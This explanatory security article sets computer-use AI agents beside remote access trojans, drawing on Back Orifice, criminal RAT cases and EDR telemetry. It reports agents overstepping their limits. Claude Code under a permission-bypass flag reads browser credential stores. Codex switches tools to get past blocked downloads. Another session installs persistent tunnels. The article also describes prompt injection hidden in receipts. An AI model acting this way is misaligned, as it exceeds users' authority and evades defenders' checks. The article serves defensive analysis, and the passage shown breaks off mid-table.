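# Telling a legitimate computer-use agent apart from a remote access trojan

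## What do a computer-use agent and a remote access trojan each do on a computer?

A computer-use agent is software in which an AI model repeatedly observes a computer, chooses an action and carries it out through the screen, keyboard, shell or other tools. (A shell is a program that accepts typed commands, such as PowerShell on Windows.) A remote access trojan, or RAT, is malware that gives an unauthorised person control of someone else's computer. People install agents to save themselves work, while criminals and spies plant trojans to steal data, watch their victims or prepare a larger attack. Yet the two do much the same things on the computer: they take screenshots, move the mouse, type, run commands, open files and exchange messages with a machine elsewhere on the internet.

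The resemblance is a problem for people who defend computers, because security software records what programs do but seldom why they do it. Even an agent approved by the IT department can come under an outsider's influence, or go beyond what its user asked, while using only permitted tools.

An ordinary office task shows why the two are hard to tell apart. An employee asks an agent to prepare the month's expense report from a folder of receipts and upload it to the finance department's website. The agent opens a browser, reads the files, fills in a spreadsheet and uploads the document. Vendors promote such uses. GitHub (2026), the software-hosting company, demonstrated its Copilot assistant on an expense-report workflow in a browser, and Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* suggests dropping receipts into a folder and asking Claude, the company's AI model, for a formatted report.

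### One cycle of a computer-use agent

The model in such an agent usually runs on its developer's servers, and a smaller program, on the computer or close to it, carries out the model's actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for software developers, describes the exchange between them. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools, 17 of them for operating the desktop. The model replies with one or more tool calls, such as a click at specific coordinates or a request for a screenshot. The program carries out the calls in order and returns the results, such as an image for a screenshot or a short acknowledgement for a click. The model examines the new image and requests the next action. This loop continues without further input from the user until the model answers in plain text instead of requesting an action. Google describes the same loop for its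 Gemini models.

For the expense report, the first screenshot might show an empty desktop. The model requests a click on the browser icon and receives a screenshot of the open browser. It then sends a request to type the finance website's address, and continues this way until it reaches the upload button. Claude can also request several actions in one reply, so a single message from outside the computer may trigger a click, some typing and a final screenshot.

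An agent can also work without going through the screen. Claude typically uses a shell and a text editor alongside the mouse and keyboard, and OpenAI's guide *Computer use* describes a variant in which the model writes and runs short scripts. The agent might create the spreadsheet of expenses with a ten-line program that never appears on the screen.

*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Microsoft, divides the cycle into five steps. In the step between looking and reasoning, the agent combines its view of the screen with the user's instructions, its memory and the task history. Text in a receipt and text from the employee therefore reach the same model. This makes prompt injection possible, where an agent reads material and takes text in it as an instruction.

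### What desktop agents can do in late 2026

Both developer guides recommend running an agent in a virtual machine or container to isolate it from the rest of the computer. Products that people install on their own desktops often run directly on the real machine. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* describes a beta feature for macOS and Windows that lets Claude click, type and open applications. Claude asks the user for permission before it uses each application, but Anthropic states that no sandbox separates Claude from the applications it is using, and its screenshots can include any private information on the screen. The beta is available on individual subscriptions but not on Team or Enterprise plans, so if the feature is found on a company laptop, it probably comes from an employee's personal account.

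OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes similar abilities for ChatGPT, including work in the user's regular Chrome browser on sites where the user is already signed in. GitHub released computer use for Copilot as a public preview on macOS and Windows on 1 October 2026. Google released computer use to paying users of Gemini on the Mac in November. Levytam (2026) reported in *Gemini for Mac Can Now Use Desktop Apps and Websites for You* that it works across files, applications and websites in a background window. Google's *Gemini Spark updates* gives an example similar to the expense report, in which the agent builds a budget spreadsheet from invoices on the user's computer.

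Computer-use agents differ in where their work runs, which affects what security software on a laptop can record. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, shell commands run in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers, and Cowork uses the laptop, through the desktop app, only for things such as local files, the browser and the screen. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* describes both cloud tasks and tasks that run on the user's own computer. Supervision also varies. Cowork users can approve actions one by one, leave the review to an automated check, or skip approvals.

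Several agents also take instructions from a second device, which makes them even more like remote-control software. OpenAI's *Working on your phone* explains how a user pairs a phone with a computer by scanning a code. The user can then start tasks, approve actions and review results from the phone while the computer works with its local files, applications and browser. OpenAI's *Remote connections*, a guide to the coding agent Codex, describes a relay service that carries traffic between the devices, while the controlled computer supplies the shell, files and login credentials. OpenAI built these features first for the Mac and then extended them to Windows, as reported in 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for iOS and Android can now start Codex work on Windows*.

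OpenAI's *Computer Use*, another Codex guide, describes an optional Mac setting that lets a task the user starts from a connected device temporarily unlock a locked Mac. Codex covers every display while the Mac is unlocked, and locks it again if it detects local use of the keyboard or pointer. An analyst unfamiliar with Codex would have good reason to worry about a program that unlocks an unattended computer, covers its screens and works under the owner's account.

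Anthropic's counterpart is Dispatch, which lets a user message Claude from a phone and have it work on the desktop. Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* warns that a manipulated instruction or a phishing link could cascade into actions that are hard or impossible to undo. Dispatch is now in limited beta, and Anthropic says it is closed to new users.

### One cycle of a remote access trojan

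A trojan follows the same kind of cycle, with a person or a script in place of the model. Someone first tricks the victim into running the trojan, or breaks into the computer and installs it. The trojan then contacts a server under the attacker's control, sends an identifier for the computer and requests a command. When the server replies with one, the trojan executes it, sends back the result, waits and requests another. Security specialists call this link command and control. The trojan normally opens the connection itself, as a desktop agent does to reach its model, because firewalls tend to block unrequested connections from outside and let ordinary web traffic out.

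Rogue Authority's *Built for an AI at the controls* (2026), an analysis that a small security blog produced with Claude, examines a Windows program that its developer named Remote AI Agent. The program enrols with a shared key, receives a personal token, polls a server for jobs and posts each result. Its 11 tools include taking screenshots, listing the buttons in each window, clicking, typing and running PowerShell. A server on the same internet domain hosted the control panel of an operation that guesses passwords for Windows remote logins.

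An operator could use such a program to reproduce the expense report one job at a time, by requesting a screenshot, opening the browser, reading the receipts and uploading the folder. The case is good evidence of how alike the two designs can be, but it is unknown whether anyone has used the program this way. The server rejected the test machine's registration, so the analysis never captured a job and could not establish what the operators did with the program, or whether a model, a person or a script was giving the orders. The program ran in a visible window with a notice that the machine was being controlled remotely, which is unusual for malware.

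### The functions side by side

The comparison also includes remote monitoring and management (RMM) tools, which are commercial products, such as Atera or ScreenConnect, that IT staff use to control and maintain computers remotely. The table shows what is typical of each kind of program, but individual products differ. Persistence, in the sixth row, means that a program is set up to restart after a logout or reboot.

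| Function | Computer-use agent | Remote access trojan | RMM tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen capture | Still screenshots that go to the AI model | Screenshots or live view, usually without the user's knowledge | Live view for a technician, often with a notice on the screen |
| Input | Clicks and typing that the model chooses | Clicks and typing from the operator; many trojans also record the victim's keystrokes | Clicks and typing from the technician |
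| Shell access | Common, though some products run commands on the vendor's servers | Almost always | Yes, including scripts for many computers at once |
| File access | Permitted folders, or whatever the user can open, depending on the product | Search, upload and download of anything within reach | File transfer and software installation |
| Remote connection | To the model's provider, sometimes also through a relay to the user's phone | To the attacker's command-and-control server | To the vendor's cloud or the company's own server |
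| Persistence | Often little: the user keeps the app open, and scheduled tasks may run in the cloud | A login entry, scheduled task or background service, often under a misleading name | A background service that starts with the computer |
| User privileges | Those of the person who runs it | Those of the infected account, often with attempts to gain more | Usually full control of the system |

No row in the table separates the legitimate programs from the malicious one. The RMM tool is closer to a trojan than the agent is on persistence and privileges. Rogue Authority's program lacks the file browser, keystroke recorder and live view that remote-access malware usually has, so it matches the agent on several rows, though it does restart at every login. Privileges are a modest clue, because Codex's computer use cannot log in as an administrator or approve the system's security prompts. Still,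 an agent can do a great deal without administrator rights. Jones and colleagues assume that it works in a session where the user has already signed in, so no one has to enter a password again.

### How security software records these actions

Companies use endpoint detection and response (EDR) software to watch for hostile programs. It records activity on endpoints (laptops, desktops and servers), raises alerts and can block actions. Sensors in the operating system record when a program starts, including its command and the account it runs under, and when a file changes, a connection opens or someone logs in. These records are called telemetry.

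A single event seldom means much, so the EDR product links events into a process tree, a record of which program started which. In the expense example, the tree might show the agent's app starting a shell, which then started the script that wrote the spreadsheet. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, a study of how to find unapproved agents on Windows computers, Canale and Soulis (2026) note that an agent at work is often such a tree, made up of a main program, the helper programs that supply its tools, and the shells and browsers that these programs control. They also note that the tree shows little when an agent edits files within its own process, because the agent starts no shell. A click in a browser that was already open would also add no branch, and the telemetry would attribute the upload to the browser, just as it would if the employee had clicked.

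Rules and statistical models then score the linked events. A typical rule flags a word processor that starts a shell that then contacts an unfamiliar address, a sequence common in attacks and rare in office work. Depending on the score and the company's settings, the product may only log the activity, alert an analyst, stop the program, or cut the computer off from the network.

Many alerts carry labels from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' goals and techniques that the American non-profit MITRE compiles from reports of real intrusions. It lists the techniques attackers use to reach each goal, or "tactic". The tactics include persistence, collection of data, command and control, and exfiltration (moving data out). Filing the harmless expense report matches several of these entries. Taking screenshots and reading local files are both collection techniques, running a script is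 an execution technique, and uploading a document to a website resembles exfiltration. A label means that attackers have used the method, but administrators and office workers use many of the same methods every day.

### Four questions that people often confuse

An analyst who finds traces of the expense report in the telemetry can ask several questions about them, and answering one does not answer the others.

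Canale and Soulis count software as an agent if it connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings. A program's name doesn't establish that it is this type of software. Rogue Authority's specimen, for example, had "AI agent" in its title but no visible link to any model.

The evidence for whether a program is authorised lies mostly outside the program, in what the computer's owner or the employer has approved. An employee may install a genuine agent from a reputable vendor on a laptop where company policy forbids it. The agent is then unauthorised, but that alone does not make it a trojan, because the law and the security industry apply further criteria. An attacker may also install a genuine agent and run it as part of an intrusion.

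A hijacked agent is an approved agent carrying out an outsider's instructions. Suppose one of the receipts contains hidden instructions to send the whole folder to another website. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude will sometimes follow such commands even when they conflict with the user's instructions. OpenAI advises developers to treat only the user's direct instructions as permission, and to treat web pages, PDF files and emails as untrusted. Checking the program, its publisher and its approval again won't reveal the hijacking, because all three are in order. According to Anthropic, the amount of damage depends almost entirely on what the agent can read and what it is allowed to do.

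*Is it exceeding its task?* A misbehaving agent is an approved agent that exceeds its authority without an outsider directing it. If the finance website rejects the spreadsheet's format, the agent might upload the file to a public conversion service that nobody mentioned. The limits of a task can depend on how the user words the request. Under OpenAI's guidance, an agent may upload a file without asking again if the user's request explicitly allowed it, but should always confirm before submitting anything to a third party on the user's behalf. The employee's request covers uploading the report to the finance website, but perhaps not pressing the button that files the claim.

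The hijacked agent and the misbehaving one could leave the same telemetry entry, showing that a browser uploaded a company file to an unfamiliar site. An analyst would need the text of the receipt and of the employee's request to tell them apart, and EDR sensors do not normally collect either.

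## What makes a remote-control program a trojan?

A remote access trojan gives control to an unauthorised person, but a program's code does not determine who is authorised. Security companies and courts have therefore considered what a program can do, whether it hides, who signed its code and whether it survives a reboot. They have also considered whether the computer's owner agreed to it, who operates it and what its maker intended it to do. People were already arguing about several of these criteria in 1999.

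### Capability and concealment

On 10 July 1999 the hacker group Cult of the Dead Cow released Back Orifice 2000 at the Defcon conference in Las Vegas and presented it as a remote administration tool for Windows networks. The name was a pun on BackOffice, Microsoft's suite of server software.

Microsoft (1999) had published its case against the program two days earlier, in an interview with Jason Garms, who managed security for Windows NT. Garms said an intruder could use it to move the mouse, open files and run programs, but granted that legitimate remote-control software did much the same. He objected that the previous year's version installed itself without asking and tried to hide, and he could see no reason for that except a wish to harm users. Microsoft had not yet obtained a copy of the new version, so it judged the makers' purpose from the older one and from their announcements.

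Cult of the Dead Cow answered on 19 July in *Don't Worry Windows Users, Everything Will BO2K*. The group pointed out that hidden operation was optional in BO2K and off by default. It then quoted Microsoft's documentation for Systems Management Server, the company's own product for administering Windows computers. Administrators could set up that product to give users no visible or audible sign of a remote session, which Microsoft said some customers had requested. The group called on Microsoft to recall Systems Management Server and on antivirus companies to start detecting it.

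This was a good reply to the claim that a hidden session is enough to make a program malicious. But Microsoft's tool could hide a session only from the person at the keyboard. The IT department that had installed the tool still knew it was there, and Microsoft told administrators in the documentation to follow company policy and local law. Back Orifice 2000 could also hide from the people who ran the computer. A reviewer who tried it for ITPro Today's *Back Orifice 2000* (1999) was able to give its process the name of a harmless program, such as Internet Explorer, and then hide the process altogether, while the commercial product pcAnywhere left traces all over the system.

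Both sides stopped arguing about capability early, because they agreed that the functions were ordinary. Sophos' *Back Orifice* noted that many commercial programs offered the same control, but objected to how the makers of Back Orifice had implemented it. Concealment was still useful as evidence, as long as one asked whom the program was hidden from.

ITPro Today's reviewer also concluded that the disguise revealed the makers' motive, and that an administration tool becomes a trojan the moment someone uses it with ill intent. These conclusions can conflict, because the first depends on the maker's purpose and the second on the operator's conduct, and a program can be a trojan by one test but not the other.

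### The maker's intent

Selling remote access tools is legal in the United States. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that prosecutors tend to call such a tool a trojan when the seller advertises it for hacking and helps buyers escape detection (KrebsOnSecurity, 2018). Two federal cases show what evidence prosecutors used.

Taylor Huddleston, a programmer in Arkansas, sold a program called NanoCore for $25. It could record keystrokes, retrieve stored passwords, turn on the webcam and show the screen live. He announced it on Hackforums, a web forum where many members discussed how to break into computers. While his case was pending, he told The Daily Beast, in *FBI Arrests Hacker Who Hacked No One*, that he had hoped to sell to school IT administrators and others with small budgets. He had posted warnings against illegal use and disabled the copies of customers he caught hacking, and at one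 point he removed the keystroke recorder and the password retrieval, which annoyed his customers. Security experts who had examined NanoCore told the outlet that nothing in its code disproved his account. One of them, Anthony Kasza of Palo Alto Networks, said it all depended on intent.

Prosecutors looked for intent outside the code. They named Hackforums eight times in the indictment. They also relied on Huddleston's other product, Net Seal, which developers used to license their software and prevent copying. One was Zachary Shames, who sold a keystroke recorder. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Arkansas Man Sentenced to Prison for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2018) states that Huddleston helped Shames distribute malware to 3,000 people, who infected 16,000 computers with it. According to the indictment, quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2017), Shames made at least a thousand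 payments to Huddleston in return. Allison Nixon, a researcher at the security company Flashpoint, told the site that the disabled copies proved little about Huddleston's sincerity, because Net Seal's licence checks also protected sellers' income.

Huddleston at first pleaded not guilty. According to KrebsOnSecurity, he changed his plea after prosecutors produced Skype logs in which he routinely helped buyers work out how to secretly compromise computers. In his July 2017 plea, he admitted that he had "acted with the purpose of furthering these unauthorized computer intrusions" (KrebsOnSecurity, 2018). A judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison.

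The evidence against Colton Grubbs of Kentucky was more direct. Grubbs sold a program called LuminosityLink for $39.99 to more than 6,000 customers and claimed that it was a legitimate tool for system administrators. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky's *Plea Agreement* (2018) he admitted the following facts:

- His marketing stressed that a buyer could install the program remotely without any notification, spy through the camera and microphone, and keep anti-malware software from removing it.
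- He sold it in a section of Hackforums for hacking tools, and answered private questions about controlling victims' computers without detection.
- He organised at least 19 other forum members into a free support team, knowing that many of the customers they helped wanted to break into computers.
- When he learned that the FBI was about to search his apartment, he gave his laptop to his roommate to hide in a car and removed the hard drives from his desktop computer. Three days later he moved more than 114 bitcoin to new addresses.

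Grubbs received a 30-month sentence, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Kentucky's *Stanford Man Sentenced to 30 Months for Computer Intrusion Crimes*. The main charge was conspiracy to access computers without authorisation and obtain information from them. The crime therefore depended on the customers not having the victims' permission, and on Grubbs knowing that.

Security software on a victim's laptop would have recorded very little of this, perhaps a silent installation or an attempt to disable the antivirus program. The advertisements, support chats and payments were on forums, Skype and PayPal, where investigators with legal powers had to collect them.

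Both men pleaded guilty, so no jury weighed the contested points, such as Huddleston's disabling of abusers' copies. Before the plea, Mark Rumold, a lawyer at the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, told KrebsOnSecurity that no precise set of facts marks where lawfully selling such a tool becomes a criminal conspiracy.

An analyst also cannot use the maker's intent to determine what one copy is doing on one computer, even though that intent settles whether the developer is guilty. Criminals use genuine RMM tools to break into companies, which the tools' makers never intended, and a researcher who installs LuminosityLink on a laboratory machine is not intruding on anyone. Even that installation may be riskier than it looks, since the developer of Blackshades, another trojan popular on Hackforums, had built in a backdoor that let him take over any machine running it.

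### Signatures and the look of a real business

A code signature cryptographically ties a program file to a named publisher and shows whether anyone has altered the file since it was signed. To sign a program, the publisher first buys a certificate from a certificate authority, a company that checks the buyer's identity. An extended-validation certificate costs thousands of dollars and requires additional checks on the business. Many people and some security products treat a valid signature as a reason to trust a program.

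*(Don't) TrustConnect*, an analysis that the security company Proofpoint published in February 2026, describes a program that a criminal developer marketed as a remote monitoring and management tool. The developer registered an internet domain on 12 January and filled the website with invented customer statistics and software documentation, which Proofpoint suspects a language model wrote. The developer used this website as a front to buy an extended-validation certificate in the name of TrustConnect Software PTY LTD, supposedly a company in Alexandra, South Africa. The certificate became valid on 27 January, and Proofpoint confirmed the same day that criminals were distributing the program.

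The software had the functions of an ordinary RMM product. From a web dashboard, customers could sort computers into groups, view system information, run commands, transfer files and open a remote desktop. They could protect their accounts with two-factor authentication. The dashboard also had an audit log that showed when each computer was registered and which commands it had run, with no apparent way to turn the log off or clear it. Such a log helps a company's managers catch a technician who abuses the tool, but in this case it mainly made it harder for the criminals to erase evidence against themselves.

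Several other facts exposed the program, starting with how it reached its victims. Criminals sent emails about taxes, meetings, shared documents and invitations to bid for contracts, with links to what looked like familiar software. The service generated these installers for its customers. Some had icons and file details copied from Zoom, Microsoft Teams, Adobe Reader and Google Meet, and another posed as a document from the US Social Security Administration. People who ran the file believed they were opening a meeting or a document, so they had not agreed to let a stranger control their computer.

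This deception also left a trace on the computer, a file that carried the name of Microsoft Teams but was signed by TrustConnect Software. The file would have passed a simple check that its signature was valid, but comparing the publisher's name with the product's name would have shown a mismatch.

The remote desktop let an operator hide activity from the victim and bypass the Windows prompt that asks for approval before a program gains administrator rights. These features are hard to explain as technical support. The hiding alone might have had an innocent explanation, as it did in Microsoft's product in 1999, but it is much more damning when combined with a disguised installer.

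The rest of the evidence came from the seller's website. The company used the same domain for its public site, the sign-up page for criminals and the command-and-control server. Customers paid $300 a month in cryptocurrency. The dashboard displayed a scrolling note with instructions to send the download link to "targets". Proofpoint also found an administrator page, hidden from ordinary customers, that listed every connected computer regardless of which customer had infected it. The page labeled these computers "Victims", which, like Grubbs's advertisements, is evidence of the seller's intent.

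Proofpoint and another research group had the certificate revoked on 6 February, but files the seller had already signed stayed valid, and existing customers could keep sending them out. Proofpoint and its partners disrupted the server on 17 February. By then the seller was testing a successor called DocConnect, and Help Net Security's *Criminals create business website to sell RAT disguised as RMM tool* concluded that the disruption had been temporary.

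### A program that announces itself

The "Remote AI Agent" sample that Rogue Authority examined in November 2026 had almost none of TrustConnect's respectable features or disguises. It was unsigned. It displayed a notice of remote control with instructions for stopping the program, and another message informing the user that it would restart at each login, through an entry under its own name.

The program's 11 tools suit an AI model better than a person, who would find it very slow to send one instruction at a time and wait for each result. However, a fixed script could also work this way.

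One of the tools runs a built-in check of the computer's security. The check reports problems that any IT department might want to know about, such as disk encryption being off. It also lists weaknesses that could let an ordinary user become an administrator, and this list could help someone repair the computer or attack it.

The strongest reason for suspicion came from outside the program. Its server shared a domain with the password-guessing operation, which collects working logins as "goods". Whoever controls a domain normally decides which servers appear under it, so one person or group probably set up both. But no job was observed during the analysis, and the operator is unknown. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, produced both Rogue Authority's analysis and the write-up, though the technical details are specific enough for another analyst to check. The write-up's conclusion that someone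 built the program for an AI is an inference, and is presented as one.

Whether this program is a trojan depends on whose computers it runs on, and the known facts fit two possibilities. The operator might install it on machines whose passwords the operation has guessed. An on-screen notice would protect nobody on an unattended server, and many owners could not read the message about restarting at login, which was in Russian. Or the operator might use the program to manage the operation's own computers, in which case it would be an administration tool used for a crime but running with the owner's full consent.

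### Which criteria survive

The table sorts the seven criteria by what the computer itself can show. What it leaves open is mostly facts about people.

| Criterion | What the computer can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The functions a program contains or uses | Nearly everything, since legitimate tools have the same ones |
| Concealment | Hidden windows, false names, a publisher that does not match the product | Whether the owner agreed to hidden operation |
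| Code signature | The publisher's name and whether the certificate is valid | Whether the publisher is a real and honest business |
| Persistence | Login entries, scheduled tasks and background services | Who wanted the program to restart, and why |
| Consent of the computer's owner | At most, which account installed the program | What the owner had approved, and whether someone tricked the user |
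| Identity of the operator | The server's address, sometimes an account name | Which person is behind them |
| Maker's intent | Hints in the features and wording | How the maker advertised the program and helped its customers |

Neither capability nor persistence distinguishes a trojan from a legitimate remote-control program. RMM tools openly restart with the computer because technicians need to reach it, and the Remote AI Agent restarted just as openly. A login entry with a false name, however, is evidence of concealment. A signature identifies the publisher only as reliably as the certificate authority checked, and it is useful when an analyst already knows and trusts that publisher. TrustConnect's signature identified only a company that the seller had made up.

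Consent and the operator's identity come closest to what the word "trojan" means. A remote-control program works as a trojan on a particular computer when someone uses it to control that computer without permission from those entitled to give it. The permission has to cover the program that is actually running and the person actually in control, so a click on a fake Teams installer does not count as permission.

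Concealment is the best visible sign that permission is missing, because people seldom need to hide what others have agreed to. It isn't conclusive, though, since Systems Management Server could hide a session that the computer's owner had approved, and a trojan on an unattended server has nobody to hide from. If a program's maker intended it for misuse, that justifies blocking it everywhere, as antivirus companies do with programs like NanoCore. But an intruder can also install a legitimate tool, so the maker's good intent doesn't show that a particular installation is legitimate.

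### An agent that the employer has not approved

Suppose the employee with the expense report installs a well-known commercial agent on a company laptop and signs in with a personal subscription, against company policy. The agent's signature is valid and names the real vendor. To the security software, it looks like a properly signed remote-control program that the IT department doesn't know about, as TrustConnect did.

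The operator is the employee, who chose the program, knows that it is running and gives it its tasks. The vendor's model selects the individual clicks, but at the employee's request. The program keeps its own name and does not hide from its user. The employer may well be unaware of the program because the employee kept quiet about it, but the program did nothing to cause this.

Consent is harder to judge because the employee who uses the laptop agreed, but the employer who owns it did not. In hidden monitoring with a product like Systems Management Server, the employer agrees but the employee may not know. Grubbs's customers had permission from neither the user nor the owner.

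On these facts, the agent is unapproved software and the employee has broken a rule. The company has good reason to remove it and find out which screenshots and files it sent to the vendor. Calling it a trojan would be a mistake, because analysts would start looking for an intruder who does not exist.

A change of operator can turn a legitimate agent into a trojan even if every file on the laptop stays the same. Some agents accept tasks from a paired phone. If a jealous colleague installed such an agent on an employee's unlocked laptop and directed it from his own phone, it would be working as a trojan, even though its signature was genuine and its maker intended no harm. The same would be true if a thief took over the employee's vendor account and sent the agent tasks. To tell these cases from legitimate use, an analyst has to learn who installed the agent, whose account it is signed in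 to and which devices can give it instructions. The laptop may hold some of this information, but the vendor's account records and a conversation with the employee are likely to settle the question sooner.

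## What does endpoint detection report when a legitimate agent works?

A legitimate agent can set off the same alerts as an intruder. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers*, a July 2026 analysis, covers seven days in June when the company's endpoint software monitored coding agents on customers' Windows computers. A coding agent is a computer-use agent that writes software and works mainly through the shell. The agents included Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They triggered rules that had previously fired almost exclusively on malicious activity.

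### A week of alerts on Windows

Sophos has blocking rules, which stop an action, and silent rules, which only record it so that the software can group it with other events. The table breaks down the hits on agents' activity by main ATT&CK tactic, counted by unique machine.

| Tactic | Share of blocking hits | Share of silent hits |
|---|---|---|
| Credential access | 56.2% | 10% or less |
| Execution | 28.8% | 11.1% |
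| Evasion | Under 4.1% | 38.5% |
| Command and control | Under 4.1% | 34.0% |

A mistaken block interrupts someone's work, so vendors tend to block only actions that ordinary programs seldom take, such as decrypting a browser's stored logins. Silent rules can cover behaviour that is much more common, including a great deal of what agents do. Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, recorded an agent that went through its loop five times in ten seconds. The developer saw one reply, while the operating system logged 64 program starts and several outgoing connections. Sophos attributes the large shares of silent detections to this sort of activity and to agents' commands that happen to resemble those of attackers.

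The two columns therefore reflect Sophos's rules as well as the agents' behavior. If Sophos changed its most frequently triggered credential rule from blocking to silent, credential access would lose much of its lead in the first column, even though the agents behaved the same way.

Another 4.1% of the blocking hits fell into Sophos's own category, "Disrupt". These came from a stricter mode called Adaptive Attack Protection. Murray explains in *Sophos Endpoint* that this mode switches on when the software detects an intruder working by hand, and then blocks actions that are usually harmless. Customers can also switch it on themselves, so a hit does not prove that the software mistook an agent for a person. In every case Sophos examined, the agent was trying to run a little-known program that did not appear malicious.

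Counting machines rather than events keeps an agent that retries a blocked command 50 times from inflating the figures. But Sophos did not publish the number of machines behind the percentages, or how many ran an agent all week without triggering a detection.

The decimals give some indication of the first number. Four rules produced the credential-access hits, with shares of 42.6%, 36.2%, 12.8% and 8.5%, which match 20, 17, 6 and 4 out of 47. The shares of the main blocking categories likewise match 41, 21 and 3 out of 73. Larger totals could round to the same percentages, but such a close fit with such small totals is unlikely to be chance. The blocking figures may well come from a few dozen machines, though Sophos has over 625,000 customer organisations according to its *AI Security 2026* (2026).

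Even an exact count of affected machines would not show how often agents cause alarms. Forty-one machines with a credential alert would be a serious problem if 100 machines ran agents, but a trivial one if 100,000 did. The percentages also don't show how many of the alerts were false, since a hijacked agent would trigger alerts in the same categories. The Hacker News also cautioned that the data come from one vendor's fleet and are not an industry census.

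Figures from other vendors don't fill the gap. Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (2026) reports a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that, in the first quarter of 2026, agents triggered detection leads at 2.5 times the rate of people. A rate per machine would mean something different from a rate per command, because agents issue commands much faster than people do. Cyberhaven (2026) put developers' adoption of coding assistants at 55.5% in June, but in a different population from the one Sophos watched. Microsoft has added an inventory of locally running agents to its Defender security product, so a company could get a better answer for its own computers by dividing its alerts by the number of machines listed there.

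### What the agents were doing

The Sophos credential rule that fires most often detects processes that decrypt a browser's stored logins with the Data Protection API, a Windows function for encrypting and decrypting a user's secrets. In one example, Claude Code was using the browsing skill from GStack, a popular pack of add-on skills for coding agents. The skill opened a browser for the agent to control, then ran PowerShell, which decrypted browser data.

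A legitimate agent may copy a browser's cookies, the small pieces of data that keep a user signed in to websites, so that it can work on those sites without logging in again. A thief wants them for the same purpose. SpecterOps' *Dough No! Revisiting Cookie Theft* (2025) explains that before Chrome 127, any program running under the user's account on Windows could decrypt Chrome's cookies. Windows therefore did not distinguish an agent's helper program from a program that steals cookies.

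Sophos judged the GStack activity almost certainly benign but still thought the rule should have fired. An audit of GStack's separate cookie-import skill gives some support to both opinions. Socket's *setup-browser-cookies* (2026) found that importing cookies suited the skill's purpose, but the surrounding package added unrelated functions, including optional remote synchronisation. It rated the risk as medium and did not call the skill malware.

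In another episode that looked worse, Claude Code, running with a permission-bypass flag, shut down the user's browser and ran a Python script that read the browser's credential stores. It also listed the logins saved in Windows Credential Manager. The script's file name is weak evidence that it was meant to recover a WordPress password, which a user might well have requested. Sophos wrote that the activity would be enough to bring one of its analysts onto a call.

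Cursor ran a PowerShell script that tried to put a second script in the Windows startup folder, where it would run at every login. Sophos's software blocked the write. The second script's filename referred to an application called EZConvert, so the agent may have been setting up a program that the user wanted. Sophos did not have the script's contents and did not reach a conclusion. The contents would have shown what would start at each login, but not whether the user had asked for it.

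### Changing methods after a failure

Codex tried to download a Python installer from python.org, the language's official site, using certutil, a Windows utility for managing certificates that can also fetch files. Sophos's software blocked the attempt. One second later Codex tried certutil again with a different save location. Ten minutes after that it tried several more variations, and three seconds later it switched to bitsadmin, another Windows utility that can download files. A different rule blocked that too. Attackers who live off the land, using tools already on the system, often download their programs with these two utilities.

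Analysts used to take a switch like this as a sign of a person at work. A script follows steps fixed in advance, so when one fails, the script usually stops, retries it or moves on to the next. Microsoft (2020) contrasted ransomware that spreads by itself, such as WannaCry, with gangs who work by hand and adapt to what they find in a network. In SC Media's *Interactive hacks went up 400% in the past two years*, John Shier, an adviser at Sophos, said that skilled intruders preferred to work by hand because they could react quickly to unforeseen problems, while less skilled ones relied more on automation. An analyst who saw a second download tool appear right after a block could reasonably infer that a person had noticed the failure and tried another way.

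When an agent's action fails, the model sees the error and can pick another method. Hernández and Lo Prete conclude that agents are closer to interactive users than to conventional programs, because what they do is determined by a prompt that changes every time. Sophos says benign agents now routinely change methods. It gives only one clear example, but the claim is plausible given how agents work.

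A change of method still shows that something on the computer is adapting to obstacles, but that something may be a legitimate agent rather than an intruder. In this case the download's source was better evidence, since python.org is where an honest user would get Python. It is less clear whether Codex stayed within its task, because a user who asks an agent to install Python has not obviously asked it to keep looking for a way past the company's security software.

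### A tunnel from a developer's Mac

In July 2026, Elastic, a search and security software company, investigated a longer sequence of events on a Mac but could not determine what it was. Its analysts reached the machine on 23 July through two separate searches. One started from a web domain with a poor reputation on VirusTotal, a service that combines verdicts from many antivirus products. The other started from several related alerts about programs that Claude Code had launched.

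The case involved tunnel services, which give a program on a laptop a public web address. The laptop opens an outgoing connection to the service, and the service passes visitors' requests back through it, so nobody has to open a port in the firewall. Developers use tunnels to show unfinished websites to other people, but intruders also use them to reach computers that the firewall would otherwise protect.

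Elastic's software had been raising alerts on this Mac since 20 July, when it classified two VPN and tunnel programs as malicious files. Such programs often get that label wrongly. On 21 July a Python script fetched data from an analytics service, and a general-purpose utility wrote to the file where Claude keeps project notes between sessions. Agents started many more programs the next day.

The main sequence came on 23 July, in a Claude Code session that needed fewer approvals because of a permission-bypass flag.

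1. **Login to a tunnel address.** A shell under Claude Code requested the login page at a free tunnel address again and again until the page answered normally. It then sent a username and password, which were visible in the recorded command.
2. **Retrieval of metrics.** The shell requested a summary from the same site and picked out a figure labelled "spend". A similar request to another tunnel address picked out "spend" and "ads".
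3. **Publication of a local service.** The session started Cloudflare's tunnel program, which contacted Cloudflare to obtain a public address. Elastic's telemetry lacked the program's arguments, so its analysts inferred from typical use that the tunnel led to an application on the Mac. A program from ngrok, another tunnel service, triggered an alert the same day.
4. **Persistence.** The session installed LaunchAgents, small files that make macOS start programs automatically and can keep them running. Their names referred to a server, several tunnels and a watchdog. The watchdog ran every 60 seconds, and the session checked that the public login page still responded.

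Each stage has an innocent and a hostile explanation.

| Stage | If the developer wanted it | If an outsider was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Login | The agent was testing the developer's own web dashboard | Someone was using a stolen password, or the repeated requests were a check-in with a command server |
| Metrics | The test included loading real figures | Someone was taking business data |
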